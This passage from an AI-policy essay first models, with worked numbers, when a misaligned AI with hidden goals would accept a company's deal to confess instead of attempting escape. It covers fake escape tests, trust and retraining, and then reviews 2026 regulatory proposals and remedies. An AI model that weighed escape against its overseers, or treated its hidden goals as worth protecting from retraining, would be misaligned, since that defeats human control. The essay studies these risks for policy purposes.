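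Suppose the AI values escape at 100 and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, so an attempt is worth 10 on average. An offer of 20 beats this only if the AI thinks the company is more than 50 per cent likely to pay. If it puts that chance at 30 per cent, the offer is worth only 6 and the AI keeps quiet. The company could double the offer, which would raise its value to 12. Alternatively, it could improve security until escape had only a 4 per cent chance of success, and the original offer would be enough. Tighter control can therefore make a deal more attractive, even when the AI has little trust in the company.

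The company will find it hard to earn the AI's trust because it controls most of what the AI sees. An AI that has been tested with many fake chances to escape may mistake a genuine offer for another test. The company could set aside one channel in which it never lies, even for testing, and publish a record of the promises it has kept. It could also have an independent trustee hold the payment. A legal right to own property would protect the AI better, though a later government could still take the property away.

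The AI might not need to be running when the payment arrived. If it wanted more paperclips to exist, a trustee could buy them while the AI's weights were in storage. But an AI that wanted to do something itself would need a promise that somebody would run it again.

A confession would give the company a reason to retrain the AI, which could erase the goals the AI had hoped to advance. The deal would therefore have to limit what the company could do next. The company would also have to guard against false confessions by an AI that had no hidden goals but wanted the reward. Paying for evidence that engineers could check, such as a hidden flaw in a program, would be safer than paying for a dramatic story. Some goals would be too harmful to fund at all.

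### Which dangers current policy covers

Policy in 2026 mostly addresses misaligned AI and people who use AI as a weapon. The most detailed plan comes from Anthropic's chief executive, in Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes five measures that a law for the leading developers should contain:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would report serious incidents.
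2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block training, internal use or release.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
4. A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successors, except on safety work.
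5. Regulators would hold back models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes five measures to hold back dangerous AI capabilities until safety work catches up. Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. The plan would help against a superintelligence and against people seeking a biological weapon. It does less about replacement, because none of the measures protects jobs or political influence, although the paper lists serious economic disruption among the risks of AI. The waiting period comes closest, since it is meant to keep people involved in AI development.

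The plan's value would depend on enforcement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports audited risk reports but worries that companies could comply with the rules without achieving their purpose. He also says that companies haven't given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

The White House accord of September 2026 covers many of the same dangers but is voluntary. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, six companies agreed to internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack into systems by themselves. These controls would help against both kinds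 of engineered harm.

The accord sets no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. In December the White House gave the companies until the 31st to hire auditors, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

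The proposal in the *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026 could affect more of the dangers. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted governments to be able to slow down, a weaker request than an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, writes that learning about OpenAI's agents and their message board made many people more alarmed. International pacing tools could also help against replacement, because they could bind competitors at the same time.

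THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code would require its models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The second requirement addresses the persistence behind the Hugging Face intrusion. The code resembles the willing-servant remedy because it puts human control above an AI's autonomy. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training at the time of publication.

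A few companies have also taken steps for the welfare of their models. In 2025 Anthropic let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, and it promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. These steps could reduce any grievance Claude might have, and saved weights would make it easier to honor a deal with an older model.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than any of these plans. They have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A president who opposes binding rules could veto the ban. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks narrower measures have a better chance, such as protecting model weights from theft and tightening controls on chip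 exports. He is less sure how much support incident reporting and kill switches have.

None of these measures directly addresses replacement. Even under a ban on superintelligence, firms could replace their staff with many cheaper systems, each below the ban's capability limit. An AI could pass every audit for safety and obedience while people kept losing income and influence to it.

Most of these measures also offer little protection against mass killing by a government, because they rely on governments to set or enforce the rules. An army's AI could pass every test of obedience and be more dangerous because it obeys. The neglect of robot rebellion is easier to defend, because the evidence for that danger is so weak.

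### Choosing without knowing which model is right

Six of the nine remedies in the first table help against at least three of the four dangers and make none worse. These are keeping AI away from weapons, solving alignment first, slowing development, building defences, limiting self-copying and keeping people in economic and political roles. Someone could support all six without deciding which model is right, but the remedies differ greatly in cost.

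Defences against pathogens and cyberattack are the easiest to justify. Much of the money spent on them would be well spent even if AI never threatened anyone, because better vaccines would save lives in a natural epidemic and secure software would stop ordinary criminals. Limits on self-copying would also hardly affect most customers, who don't need an AI that can move itself to another computer.

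Slowing development has greater drawbacks, because it delays new medicines and other benefits. But governments can end a slowdown that proves unnecessary, while they may be unable to take back rights from AIs that have grown rich or numerous. This is a reason to slow down before granting broad rights. Governments still have reason to draft the laws early, because Salib and Goldstein expect the danger of war to begin as soon as an AI has a realistic chance of winning.

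Whether to grant those rights depends on how people weigh the dangers. Nobody has reliable figures for this choice, but suppose rights would cut the chance of a violent conflict from 6 to 3 per cent and raise the chance of replacement from 20 to 25 per cent. Someone who thought the two outcomes equally bad would oppose granting the rights, while someone who thought violent conflict twice as bad as replacement would support it.

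Smaller steps don't require such a judgement. Developers can save old weights, keep their promises to models and avoid needless cruelty in tests. These steps give an AI almost no power and would matter if it turned out to have moral status or a grievance.

Other protections would make willing servants safer. They should refuse to help with mass killing, whoever gives the order, and a tax on their work could reduce their advantage over human workers.

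Human roles need the most deliberate protection, because competition erodes them even when nobody wants that. An official who approves every AI recommendation without understanding it has a job but no influence. People in these roles need the authority to reject a recommendation and enough practice to do the work themselves when they do. A port that kept such staff would lose traffic to one that didn't, so a rule requiring them would have to cover every port. Turning off the scheduling software one day a month would show whether the staff could still run the terminal without it.
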